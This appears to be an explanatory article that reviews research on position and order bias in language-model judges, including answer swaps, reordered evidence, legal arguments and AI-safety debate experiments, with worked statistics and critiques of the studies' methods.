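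first position wins twice / second position wins twice = e^(d + b) / e^(d − b) = e^(2b)

The quality difference cancels out, so the lean, b, is half the natural logarithm of this ratio, however close the pairs are. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, the ratio was about 52 to 1, so b is about 2.0. For GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first, the two outcomes were almost equally common, so b is about −0.04, which is almost no overall lean despite a flip rate of 24%.

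A lean near zero doesn't prove that position has no effect. The model uses one value of b for every pair, so opposite effects could cancel out if a judge favours the first position on some kinds of question and the second on others.

A judge can also lean strongly toward one answer position and still give very repeatable verdicts, as Norman and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B.

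### What the BayesJudge estimates mean

Zhang and colleagues estimated the position term for three judges on SummEval. Negative values favour the second answer.

| Judge | Published estimate (β) | Chance of choosing the second of two equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the published estimates and leaves out ties. Zhang and colleagues add β to the first answer's score and subtract it from the second's, so the log-odds shift by b = 2β. For GPT-4o-mini and two equally good answers, the log-odds that the first one wins are 2 × (−0.57) = −1.14. The odds are e^(−1.14) = 0.32, and the probability is 0.32/1.32, or about 24%, so the second answer wins about 76% of the time. Without the doubling, the second answer's figure would be 64%.

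The raw counts provide a check on the published estimates. GPT-4o-mini chose the first position twice on 27 pairs and the second position twice on 273. Half the logarithm of 27/273 is −1.16, close to the published −1.14. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position twice on 794 pairs and the first position twice on only one. The same calculation gives −3.3 instead of the published −4.7, but the −3.3 depends heavily on that single pair. By either figure, Haiku would choose the second of two equally good summaries at least 96% of the time.

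Zhang and colleagues put the article before the summaries. When Zarei and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with the same layout, it leaned towards the second summary there too, so its lean is at least consistent across two sets of news summaries.

### Why close pairs flip more often

Suppose a judge has no randomness and chooses X whenever its log-odds of choosing X are above zero. If the quality difference between the answers is larger than the judge's lean toward one position, it will choose the same answer in both orders. If the lean is larger, which happens only when the judge finds the answers close, it will choose the same position in both orders.

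Randomness blurs this boundary but leaves the pattern intact. These are the flip rates that the model predicts when the judge has to pick a winner:

| Quality difference (d) | No lean (b = 0) | Lean towards the first position (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 21% | 29% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% |

A judge with a substantial lean will look steady when most pairs are easy. If 10% of the pairs have no quality difference and the rest have a difference of 4, the judge with b = 1 flips on about 11% of them. If 90% have no quality difference, the same judge flips on about 55%. In both sets, the judge picks the first position in both orders about seven times as often as it picks the second position in both orders.

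Experiments broadly support this account. In *Judging the Judges*, a study of position bias across many judges, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the bias is stronger when the answers are closer in quality. Yorke found the same pattern in repeated runs, where GPT-4.1 changed far more verdicts in close contests than in clear ones.

Zarei and colleagues' results are less clear. They scored how similar the two summaries in each pair were in content, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs whose verdict flipped averaged 0.876 and the rest averaged 0.868, a negligible difference. But summaries with nearly identical content can differ in quality, for example if one gets a number wrong, and very different summaries can be equally good. Nearly all the pairs were also very similar, which made any effect of similarity hard to detect. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they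 see no clear difference between the summaries. Their data are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

*BabelJudge* also shows that how close two answers seem depends on the judge. A person would usually notice that an answer was missing its ending or had wrong numbers, but a small model may detect little difference between that answer and an intact one, especially in a language it handles poorly.

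Flip rates from different datasets are therefore not comparable. Zheng and colleagues compared two answers from the same model, Ai and colleagues moved one advertisement within a fixed answer, and SummEval contains summaries from 16 systems of varying quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used another dataset and found flip rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Comparing GPT-4's consistency of 65% in 2023 with the eight newer judges' average of about 69% on advertisements reveals almost nothing about whether judges have improved. To measure improvement, a tester would have to give the old and new judges the same pairs, with the same prompt and the same rule for ties.

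## What happens when the evidence is reordered

A set of documents can be arranged in many orders, whereas two rival answers have only two. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* tested 18 models in May 2026. When the order of the supporting passages changed, its six commercial models gave more than one answer to between 13% and 40% of questions, though some of those answers would have changed without any reordering.

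### Sampling the orders

Any of n documents can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 can come second, and so on, so there are n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, written n!. This number grows so quickly that testers usually run only a sample. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on all 120 orders of five search results, but they say that generating an answer for every order is prohibitive at scale.

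The tester shuffles only the documents and keeps everything else fixed, so any difference beyond the judge's ordinary noise comes from the order.

A sample can miss orders that change the verdict. Suppose one order in ten leads a judge to answer NO and the rest lead to YES. Six orders drawn at random will all give YES about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and the tester would then record the case as stable. Noise in the judge's answers has the opposite effect, because it adds to the count of cases whose verdict changed at least once.

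### Why position can change a document's weight

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the model's representation of a word using other words. A mask limits attention to the word itself and the words before it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, because the model learns by predicting the next word and must not have access to it in advance.

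In the library case, a model that reads the council's web page first has to represent the opening hours before it reaches the log of fourteen books lent that Sunday. If the web page comes last, the model can draw on the log when it represents the hours, so the same words lead to a different representation.

The mask favours early text in deep networks, according to the mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025). Later words draw on early words both directly and through the words in between, which have already drawn on the early ones. Each layer adds to this effect. Many models also encode the distance between words in a way that favours nearby text. The judge writes its verdict at the end of the prompt, so this encoding favours the last document.

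*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds that each layer also carries forward a copy of a word's previous representation. In this analysis, the combination often produces a U-shape, with the start and end of the text having the most influence, which could help explain why models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long prompt. Training also affects position bias, so the theory can't be used to predict which order a particular judge will favour.

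The position of the most important document only partly explains why order matters. When Zhang and colleagues kept the document containing the answer first and shuffled the other four, the models' answers still varied substantially. The five documents totaled fewer than 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the length of the prompt wasn't the cause.

### Results from current models

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* shuffled either short passages or whole documents. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave at least two different answers across six runs.

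| Model | Passages shuffled | Documents shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 13 | 8 |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 20 | 13 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 33 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 40 | 27 |
| Average of all 18 models | 41 | 26 |

These models were answering questions, not judging cases. For open-ended questions, scoring compared short pieces of text, so "New York" in one order and "New York City" in another could count as a change. A judge limited to YES or NO has fewer ways to change its verdict.

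Noise also accounts for much of the inconsistency. On a set of hard medical questions, the researchers ran each question six times in its original order. Gemini-Pro 3.1 gave more than one answer to 11% of the questions without reordering and to 20% with it. For Gemini-Flash 3, the figures were 15% and 21%. Reordering therefore added nine percentage points for Pro and six for Flash. The researchers ran this control only on the two Gemini models, so the other rows in the table have no baseline.

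In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested seven judges that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. When they reordered the evidence for 98 proposals, six of the judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the proposals, and the seventh did so on 7%.

### The library case in six orders

A count of changed verdicts leaves out how close the judge came to changing the others, but a tester who can see the judge's probabilities can measure this. Suppose a judge gives too much weight to whatever it reads first. These invented figures show its probability of answering YES in the library case, where YES is the better verdict.

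| Order of the documents | Probability of YES | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Log, newspaper, web page | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Log, web page, newspaper | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Newspaper, log, web page | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Newspaper, web page, log | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Web page, log, newspaper | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Web page, newspaper, log | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average probability is 0.70, and the average distance from it is about 0.18. A judge that always gives its more likely verdict answers YES in four orders and NO in the two that begin with the web page. If the tester compares the original order with one other chosen at random, the verdict changes 40% of the time. Three orders chosen at random include both verdicts 80% of the time.

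Leon Chlon, Ahmed Karim and MarcAntonio Awada study these quantities in *Predictable Compression Failures*. They write q_π for the probability of a verdict when the evidence is in order π, and q̄ for the average over all orders. The spread is the average absolute difference between q_π and q̄, and here it is 0.18.

### How the spread can grow with more documents

Chlon, Karim and Awada prove an upper limit on the spread. They work in log-odds and ask how much the log-odds of the verdict can change when one document moves from place t to place t + 1, whatever the order of the others. Adding up the largest such change for every place and every document gives a total, V. Then

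spread ≤ V / 4

The 4 appears because a one-unit change in log-odds changes the probability by at most 1/4.

The growth of V depends on how quickly position stops mattering further down the list. Suppose that, for all the documents together, moves from first to second place can change the log-odds by at most C, moves from second to third by C/2, moves from third to fourth by C/3, and so on. Then

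V ≤ C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) ≈ C × (ln n + 0.58)

so the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. (The paper prints the 0.58 with a minus sign, a slip that doesn't affect the rate of growth.) With C = 0.2, the limit on the spread is about 0.08 for 3 documents, 0.14 for 10 and 0.23 for 60. Twenty times as many documents only triple it.

The limit's logarithmic growth depends on these assumptions. If the effect of a move fades more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, the limit grows with the square root of n. If it fades faster, as 1/t², the limit levels off. C also has to stay fixed as the list gets longer, which happens if the documents share a fixed amount of influence, so each counts for less in a longer list. If each new document added as much sensitivity as the earlier ones, C would grow too. The result is only an upper limit, so a judge whose spread is tiny at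 every length also satisfies it.

The paper gives another limit that needs no assumption about position. It uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The spread can't exceed the square root of half the average KL divergence between the probabilities in each order and the averaged probabilities. For the library figures, this limit is 0.22, not far above the actual spread of 0.18.

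### What averaging gains

Averaging the probabilities over several orders removes much of the effect of any one order. To measure the gain, Chlon, Karim and Awada use log loss, a penalty of −ln q for giving probability q to the verdict being scored. In the library case, the average penalty for YES over the six orders is 0.405. Averaging the six probabilities first gives 0.70, which has a penalty of −ln 0.70 = 0.357, a gain of 0.049.

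This gain can never be negative, because the penalty rises more steeply as q approaches zero, so a probability below the average adds more penalty than one equally far above it removes. But a gain doesn't mean the averaged verdict is right. Suppose the library had been shut. The penalty for the correct verdict, NO, would average 1.432 across single orders and fall to 1.204 after averaging. That is a larger gain, yet the averaged judge would still answer YES.

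### The experiment with 3,059 questions

To test the theory, Chlon, Karim and Awada turned four public collections of questions and claims into yes-or-no decisions, each with 3 to 60 short pieces of evidence. They added a set with insufficient or outdated evidence, bringing the total to 3,059 decisions. Two small, compressed models made each decision with the evidence in up to 16 different orders.

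| | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in spread per unit of log n | 0.377 | 0.147 |
| Share of the variation in spread that the fitted line explains | 74% | 52% |
| Average penalty in a single order | 0.371 | 0.293 |
| Penalty after averaging the orders | 0.267 | 0.283 |

The spread rose with the number of documents. Averaging across orders helped Qwen much more than Llama, and equal weights worked almost exactly as well as weights fitted to the data.

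The shuffling method may have produced part of the rise in spread. The researchers divided each list into six consecutive bands and shuffled only within them. With 60 documents, each band holds ten, so a document can move up to nine places. With six or fewer, each band holds at most one, so nothing moves and the spread is zero, but the fitted line includes those short lists. In a further test without bands, GPT-4.1-mini's spread also rose roughly with log n, which partly answers this objection.

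The size of Qwen's slope is also hard to interpret. With natural logarithms, as in the theorem, a slope of 0.377 implies that the spread rises by 1.13 between 3 and 60 documents, but the spread of a set of probabilities cannot exceed 0.5. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that spread grows with the number of documents than it gives for the size of that growth.

Each penalty is based on the verdict the model preferred in the original order, whether or not that verdict was correct. A lower penalty therefore shows only that the order changed the probabilities, although the paper elsewhere describes the results as gains on the correct labels.

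Larger models had far smaller slopes: 0.0047 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.0082 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.0035 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Much of the difference may be because these models were more certain. Increasing the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but increasing them from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Measured in log-odds, the slopes for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini were still 0.244 and 0.183. The position of evidence may therefore still affect these models, but rarely change a verdict except in close cases.

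### Bayesian on average

Order makes no difference to someone who combines independent pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds that the library was open start at 1 to 1. The lending log multiplies them by 4, the newspaper multiplies them by 3 and the web page divides them by 4. The final odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, in whatever order the documents are read.

Some researchers have concluded from order effects that language models don't reason in a Bayesian way. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that a model can depart from the Bayesian answer in each single order and still be close to it on average. Their main result splits the model's extra penalty, compared with an exact Bayesian prediction, into two parts:

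average extra penalty in a single order = extra penalty of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging

A large and persistent spread therefore increases a model's extra penalty, so a model whose extra penalty is small on average across orders can't have a large spread.

The researchers tested this on a task whose exact answer they could calculate. Qwen2.5 models read 256 zeros and ones from a source with an unknown bias and predicted the next symbol. After a 1% adjustment to avoid extreme probabilities, the extra penalty was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model.

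This is only mildly reassuring for a judge. Sequences of zeros and ones are much simpler than documents, and a user who runs a judge once sees the verdict for only one order of the evidence. Chlon and colleagues also tested averaging on questions with documents, but they don't claim large gains in accuracy. Chlon and Awada worked on both papers, which share much of their theory, so this one doesn't independently confirm the other.

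### A rule for when to answer

Chlon, Karim and Awada also use the spread to decide whether a model should answer or abstain:

1. Run the case in several orders and record the probability of the correct verdict in each.
2. Choose a target reliability, such as 95%, and calculate the KL divergence between that target and the lowest probability recorded. This is the information required.
3. Calculate the average KL divergence between a trusted reference verdict and the model's probabilities. This is the information budget.
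4. Answer if the budget is at least as large as the requirement, and otherwise abstain.

When the reference is the known correct label, the budget is the average penalty from the previous calculations. In the library case, the budget is 0.405. The lowest probability is 0.40, which gives a requirement of 0.698. This exceeds the budget, so the judge abstains.

The researchers audited the rule on 528 held-out questions, using six orders and a version of Gemma-2-9B they had trained on four of the five sources. The model abstained on 24.1% of the questions. The reported hallucination rate among its answers was 0.0% to 0.7%, and its choice to answer or abstain matched the label on 96.2% of questions. The match was 94.7% with three orders and 97.1% with twelve.

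Only 80.5% of the answers were correct on the original task. The hallucination rate can still be low because the paper defines hallucination by a separate yes-or-no test. The audit also covers only one model, trained on material from mostly the same sources.

A bigger limitation is that the rule used the correct labels, and someone who already has those doesn't need a judge. The paper suggests replacing the labels with a database lookup, a software test or a separate checker with a known error rate, but the audit didn't test any of these.

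The formula also fails to stop a judge that is consistently wrong, although the researchers designed it to catch such cases. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.1 in every order of the evidence. Its budget is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and its requirement is 1.99, so under the rule it answers. When the correct label is the reference, the budget grows as the judge gets worse. The same pattern appears in the paper's experiment with four pieces of evidence per question, where each additional piece that supported the answer lowered the measured budget by 0.375 while hallucinations became rarer.

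### Diagnoses from evidence that arrives one piece at a time

The order of evidence can also affect when a model commits to an answer. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,050 medical cases, each with ten possible diagnoses and about 26 pieces of evidence. After each piece, the model could wait or submit a final diagnosis. Three other models had marked the point where the evidence first singled out the correct diagnosis, which came after 21 pieces on average. The researchers reordered only the evidence before that point.

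Reordering the evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model submitted a different diagnosis, or submitted a diagnosis in only one of the two orders. In a later comparison, 44.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's outcomes changed, though it also submitted no diagnosis in 59.8% of the original cases.

These figures isolate the effect of order less well than a test in which the model reads all the evidence before answering. In 99.1% of cases, for example, Qwen3-8B submitted a diagnosis before it had sufficient evidence. Reordering the evidence for such a model usually changes which facts it has seen by the time it answers. The figures also include ordinary noise. For comparison, changing only the letters attached to the ten diagnoses altered 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes.

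To compare decisions based on the same facts, Feng and colleagues looked only at pairs of runs in which the model had waited until the evidence was sufficient in both orders. Excluding Qwen3-8B, which waited that long in only seven cases, the final outcomes still differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of pairs.

The models' beliefs at that point were similar but not identical. Feng and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to each of the ten diagnoses and compared these probabilities between the two orders using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 0.69. The averages were between 0.009 and 0.044. With only two possible diagnoses, a change from 80% to 70% in the probability of one of them gives a divergence of about 0.007, and a change from 90% to 60% gives about 0.063.

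Similar beliefs can lead to different outcomes because the model also has to decide whether to stop. A model that assigns 80% probability to the correct diagnosis might submit it when the evidence comes in one order and wait when it comes in the other. If it waits, it could switch to another diagnosis as more evidence arrives, or reach the end without answering. The average difference in belief can also be small even if beliefs differed a lot in a few cases. If a judge must choose YES or NO immediately, reordering the evidence would change its answer only if its belief moved far enough to cross the boundary between the two.

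Some of the reordered cases may have justified a different conclusion, even when the researchers shuffled findings only within a clinical stage, because neighbouring findings can depend on each other. In one of their examples, part of the eardrum is drawn inwards on examination, and the next item describes "the remainder" of the eardrum as dull and thick. If those two items are reversed, the reader can't tell what "the remainder" refers to. The order of the tests is also informative, because a doctor's choice of test shows what the doctor suspected.

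### When the documents contradict each other

The order of the evidence could matter most when two sources disagree and nothing else in the case shows which is right. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, built 802 simple questions of this kind. One source was a passage of text, and the other was a short database entry, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". The researchers made one source false, warned the models that the evidence might conflict, and asked each question with the sources in both orders.

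The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model's answers exactly matched the correct ones when the true source came first than when it came last. A negative number means the model did better when the true source came last.

| Model | Database entry false | Text false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −3.7 | −7.6 |
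| GPT-5.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | −2.6 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | −3.6 | −1.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Testing both kinds of conflict helps distinguish the effect of position from a preference for one type of source. Open-Mistral-7B did better when the true source came first, whether that source was the text or the database entry, which suggests that it favours whichever source comes first. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in both cases when the true source came last. Order made a large difference to GPT-4o's results only when the database entry was false, so position affected them mainly in combination with the type of source.

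Models trained to reason at length before answering generally had smaller gaps. The average gap, regardless of direction, was 2.2 points for the three reasoning models in each kind of conflict. For the nine general models, it was 5.5 points when the database entry was false and 4.8 when the text was false. But three models are a small sample, and GPT-5.1, which Zhao and colleagues class as a general model, had smaller gaps than two of the reasoning models.

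These gaps are differences between averages, so gains and losses may have cancelled out. For o3-mini, the 0.2-point gap is a net difference of about two questions out of 802, but many more of its answers could have changed.

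## What happens when opposing sides speak in a different order

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 set-ups of model judges on hard legal cases. Each judge read arguments from two opposing sides and picked a winner. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of those changes were noise, but the study's baseline makes it hard to tell how many.

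### How this differs from swapping two answers

A judge comparing two chatbot answers evaluates the answers themselves, but a judge hearing two opposing sides uses their arguments to decide something else, such as which party should win a lawsuit. It can properly find for the side that argued badly if the facts and the law favour that side. A judge with a position bias between answers may show the same bias between opposing sides, but it can also base its decision on the facts of the case.

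The verdicts are also easier to compare. Each one names a party, so the tester doesn't have to work out which party was "A" and which was "B" after the swap.

### A finished exchange or a new one

One way to change the speaking order is to show the judge a finished exchange again with the sides in the other order. This works only if neither side's text depends on having come first or second.

The other way is to hold a new exchange in which the other side speaks first. In the library case, suppose the side that says the library was open speaks first and cites the lending log. Its opponent can reply that staff might have recorded the loans while the library was closed. If the opponent speaks first, it cites the usual opening hours, and the other side replies with the lending log, which nobody then challenges. The judge reads different arguments in the two exchanges, so a different verdict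 may be correct.

A new exchange also adds noise, because the models arguing each side would write something different even if the order stayed the same. To allow for this, a tester can run the exchange several times with the same side opening and count how often the verdict changes. A new exchange is still the right way to test whether opening a debate is an advantage, but presenting a finished debate again in a different order is a better way to test whether the judge is stable.

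### Fifteen cases on which judges had disagreed

Suttle and Lillis wanted cases without an easy answer, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one human judge had dissented. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. A model summarised the facts and the legal question in each.

Four other models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) then acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The judge read the facts, the question and one argument for each party, reasoned step by step, and named the party that should win. Most of the 20 set-ups came in pairs that ran the same model, or two closely related models, with more and with less reasoning.

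To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis took the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 and presented them again with the sides reversed. Neither advocate had seen the other's argument, so neither text was a reply that depended on coming second. But the reversal also changed which party's name came first in the closing question, so the test can't show whether the judges responded to the order of the arguments or the order of the names.

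GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least. Evenly matched advocates might well have produced more flips.

### Separating a lean from other flips

Suttle and Lillis report how often the result flipped and how often the party presented first won, counting both orders. Together, these two figures show which way the flips went. Let F be the share of pairs in which the first-placed party won both times, and S the share in which the second-placed party did. Then

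F + S = flip rate

F − S = 2 × (first-placed party's share of all verdicts) − 1

Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking had a flip rate of 21.6%, and the first-placed party won 40.9% of the time. F − S is therefore −18.2%, so F is about 1.7% and S is about 19.8%. Nearly all of the model's flips favoured the party placed second.

The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation.

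| Judge | Flip rate | First-placed party won twice | Second-placed party won twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, extended thinking | 21.6% | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner 3.1 | 24.1% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
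| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 30.2% | 27.6% |

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict most often when the speaking order changed, but it had almost no lean toward either position. Its flip rate was close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. A tester who looked only at how often each position won would have missed the problem.

Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant lean in eight of the 20 set-ups, three towards the first party and five towards the second. Their test probably misses some leans. It checks whether the first-placed party's share of all verdicts differs from 50%, but a pair that doesn't flip always adds one win for each position, which pulls the share towards 50%. The published shares for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget are consistent with 116 pairs, of which 21 flipped, 18 towards the second party and 3 towards the first. The p-value is 0.057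 for all the verdicts, just short of significance, but about 0.0015 for the 21 flips alone. Testing only the flips finds a lean in at least 12 of the 20 set-ups, though with 20 tests, one of these could easily be a false positive.

### What the baseline leaves open

To show that the flips weren't just noise, Suttle and Lillis compared them with how consistently each judge answered when it saw no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger thinking budget, for example, gave its most common verdict on a case in 92% of these trials. They conclude that, for almost every judge, reversing the order caused substantially more variation in verdicts than there was without arguments.

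The two figures can't be compared directly. If a judge gives its most common verdict on a case with probability c, two runs on that case disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), which is more than 1 − c unless c is 0.5 or 1. The average disagreement also depends on how the inconsistency is spread across cases. With an average c of 0.92, it could be as low as 8%, if a few cases are coin tosses and the rest are certain, or as high as 14.7%, if every case is equally uncertain. Gemini's flip rate of 11.2% is within that range, so its flips could all be noise.

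For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range is 3% to 6%, far below its flip rate of 18.1%. For GPT-5-nano, the range is 28% to 40% and the flip rate is 57.8%. The flip rate is above the top of the range in 15 of the 20 set-ups, though sometimes only slightly.

Even on the right scale, a judge that sees no arguments is doing a different task. Two good arguments might make a case closer and the verdict noisier, or one strong argument might settle it. The proper baseline is the same prompt, with the arguments, run a second time in the original order. The imbalance between the two directions of flips doesn't depend on this baseline, because noise alone should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. Haiku's flips split 23 to 2, so order clearly affected its verdicts. Gemini's split 8 to 5, which is no evidence of an effect.

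### Identical legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), an earlier study, shows how inconsistent judges can be when the arguments are included. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme prepared 500 questions from American federal appeals with one dissenting judge, the collection from which Suttle and Lillis took their American cases. Each question gives the facts in three paragraphs and each side's best arguments in one. They asked three models every question 20 times in identical words at temperature zero.

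| Judge | Questions on which the verdict ever changed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

These figures count every question on which the judge's answer changed at least once in 20 runs, so they can't be compared directly with the flip rates of 11% to 58%. A judge that splits 19 to 1 on a question gives different answers in 10% of pairs of runs, and one that splits 10 to 10 does so in about 53%. GPT-4o's 43% could therefore mean that two runs disagree on between 4% and 23% of questions. The upper end of that range would account for many of the flips that Suttle and Lillis observed in similar judges, though these three models are older than most of theirs.

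The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three changed their verdict on only 24 of the 500, though that is about twice the 11 or 12 expected by chance if the models' instabilities were unrelated. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same considerations differently. Nothing in either answer alone would suggest to a reader that the model might have decided the other way.

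### When low persuadability is a bad sign

Suttle and Lillis designed their main experiment to measure how much a judge's verdict depends on who argues the case. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and about 90% of the time, depending on the judge. A judge that hardly responds to the advocate could be forming its own view of the law, or it could be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one.

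GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge by this measure, but it also changed its verdict most often when the sides swapped order. In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave each judge a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, against the verdict it had reached on its own. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger thinking budget, only 7%. GPT-5-nano was easily swayed by one argument and judged almost at random when given two, so its low persuadability score didn't reflect independence. The order test can catch this problem without any new arguments.

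### Debates between models in 2024 and 2025

AI safety researchers have studied debate as a way for a weaker judge, human or model, to supervise stronger models. Two models defend opposite answers to a question, and the judge picks the one it thinks is correct. The early experiments used judge models that are now old, but they show both ways of changing the order.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. They found strong biases in their model judges, which included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. To reduce position bias, they showed each debate to the judge twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. The design suited this swap because both debaters wrote at the same time in each round and each saw a transcript with its own arguments first,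 so neither wrote as the second speaker.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, generated new debates for the reversed order. Their judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges often showed position bias, more so in debates than when they answered without one. Yet using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising which answer comes first is enough.

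Picking one speaking order at random for each debate is a sound way to measure a judge's average accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks first and 60% when it speaks second. Its average is 70% whether the tester runs every debate in both orders or picks one at random. But with only one order per debate, the tester can't tell which verdicts would have flipped in the other order.

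Kenton and colleagues also compared debates in which both sides wrote at once with debates in which the second speaker could read and answer the first. The judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two. Having the last word could still have helped the second speaker, because that speaker was on the correct side in some debates and the wrong side in others, so gains and losses in accuracy could have cancelled out.

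In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) used debates between copies of GPT-4o to classify news stories as real or fake. Five judges, also GPT-4o, divided 35 points between the two sides. For 200 stories, the researchers reversed which side spoke first, apparently with fresh arguments each time. The verdict changed on 12 of them, or 6%. In all 12, the score moved by no more than five points, so these were close cases. Han and colleagues describe the system as robust to speaking order.

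The researchers didn't repeat any debates in the same order, so it's unknown how many of the 12 changed verdicts would have changed anyway. A second test, which offers a rough comparison, renamed the sides from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic". This changed the verdict on 9 of the 200 stories. Reversing the order therefore had almost the same effect as changing the two labels, and fresh arguments could explain much of both effects.

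### People judging debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested people instead of models as judges. They recruited 369 adults online, and each read one debate that language models had written about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns, each speaking three times to set the scene, make its case and then reply. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

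In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length. They rewrote each side equally often, so the rewriting doesn't explain the difference. The difference was even larger in the debates they left alone (75% against 32%), though only 72 people judged those.

The design can't establish that speaking order caused this difference, though a difference this large would be alarming if it did. There were only four stories. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so any difference in difficulty between the two pairs would look like an effect of order.

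The stories did produce very different results. Among the people who explained their choice, these were the shares who picked the culprit:

| Story | Side accusing the culprit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Spoke first | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | Spoke first | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Spoke second | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Spoke second | 29% |

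If order had no effect and chance decided which two of the four stories had the culprit's accuser speak first, the two easiest stories would both be in that group one time in six. The published p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if the 369 people were independent evidence about order, but only the four stories are.

Liu and colleagues also had six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the same debates, but didn't analyse whether speaking order affected their verdicts. In the four debates that weren't rewritten, the models were right 5 times out of 12 when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 times out of 12 when it spoke second. This difference is in the opposite direction to the human result, so it doesn't support the idea that people and models share a preference for the first speaker. With so few verdicts, though, it could easily be chance.

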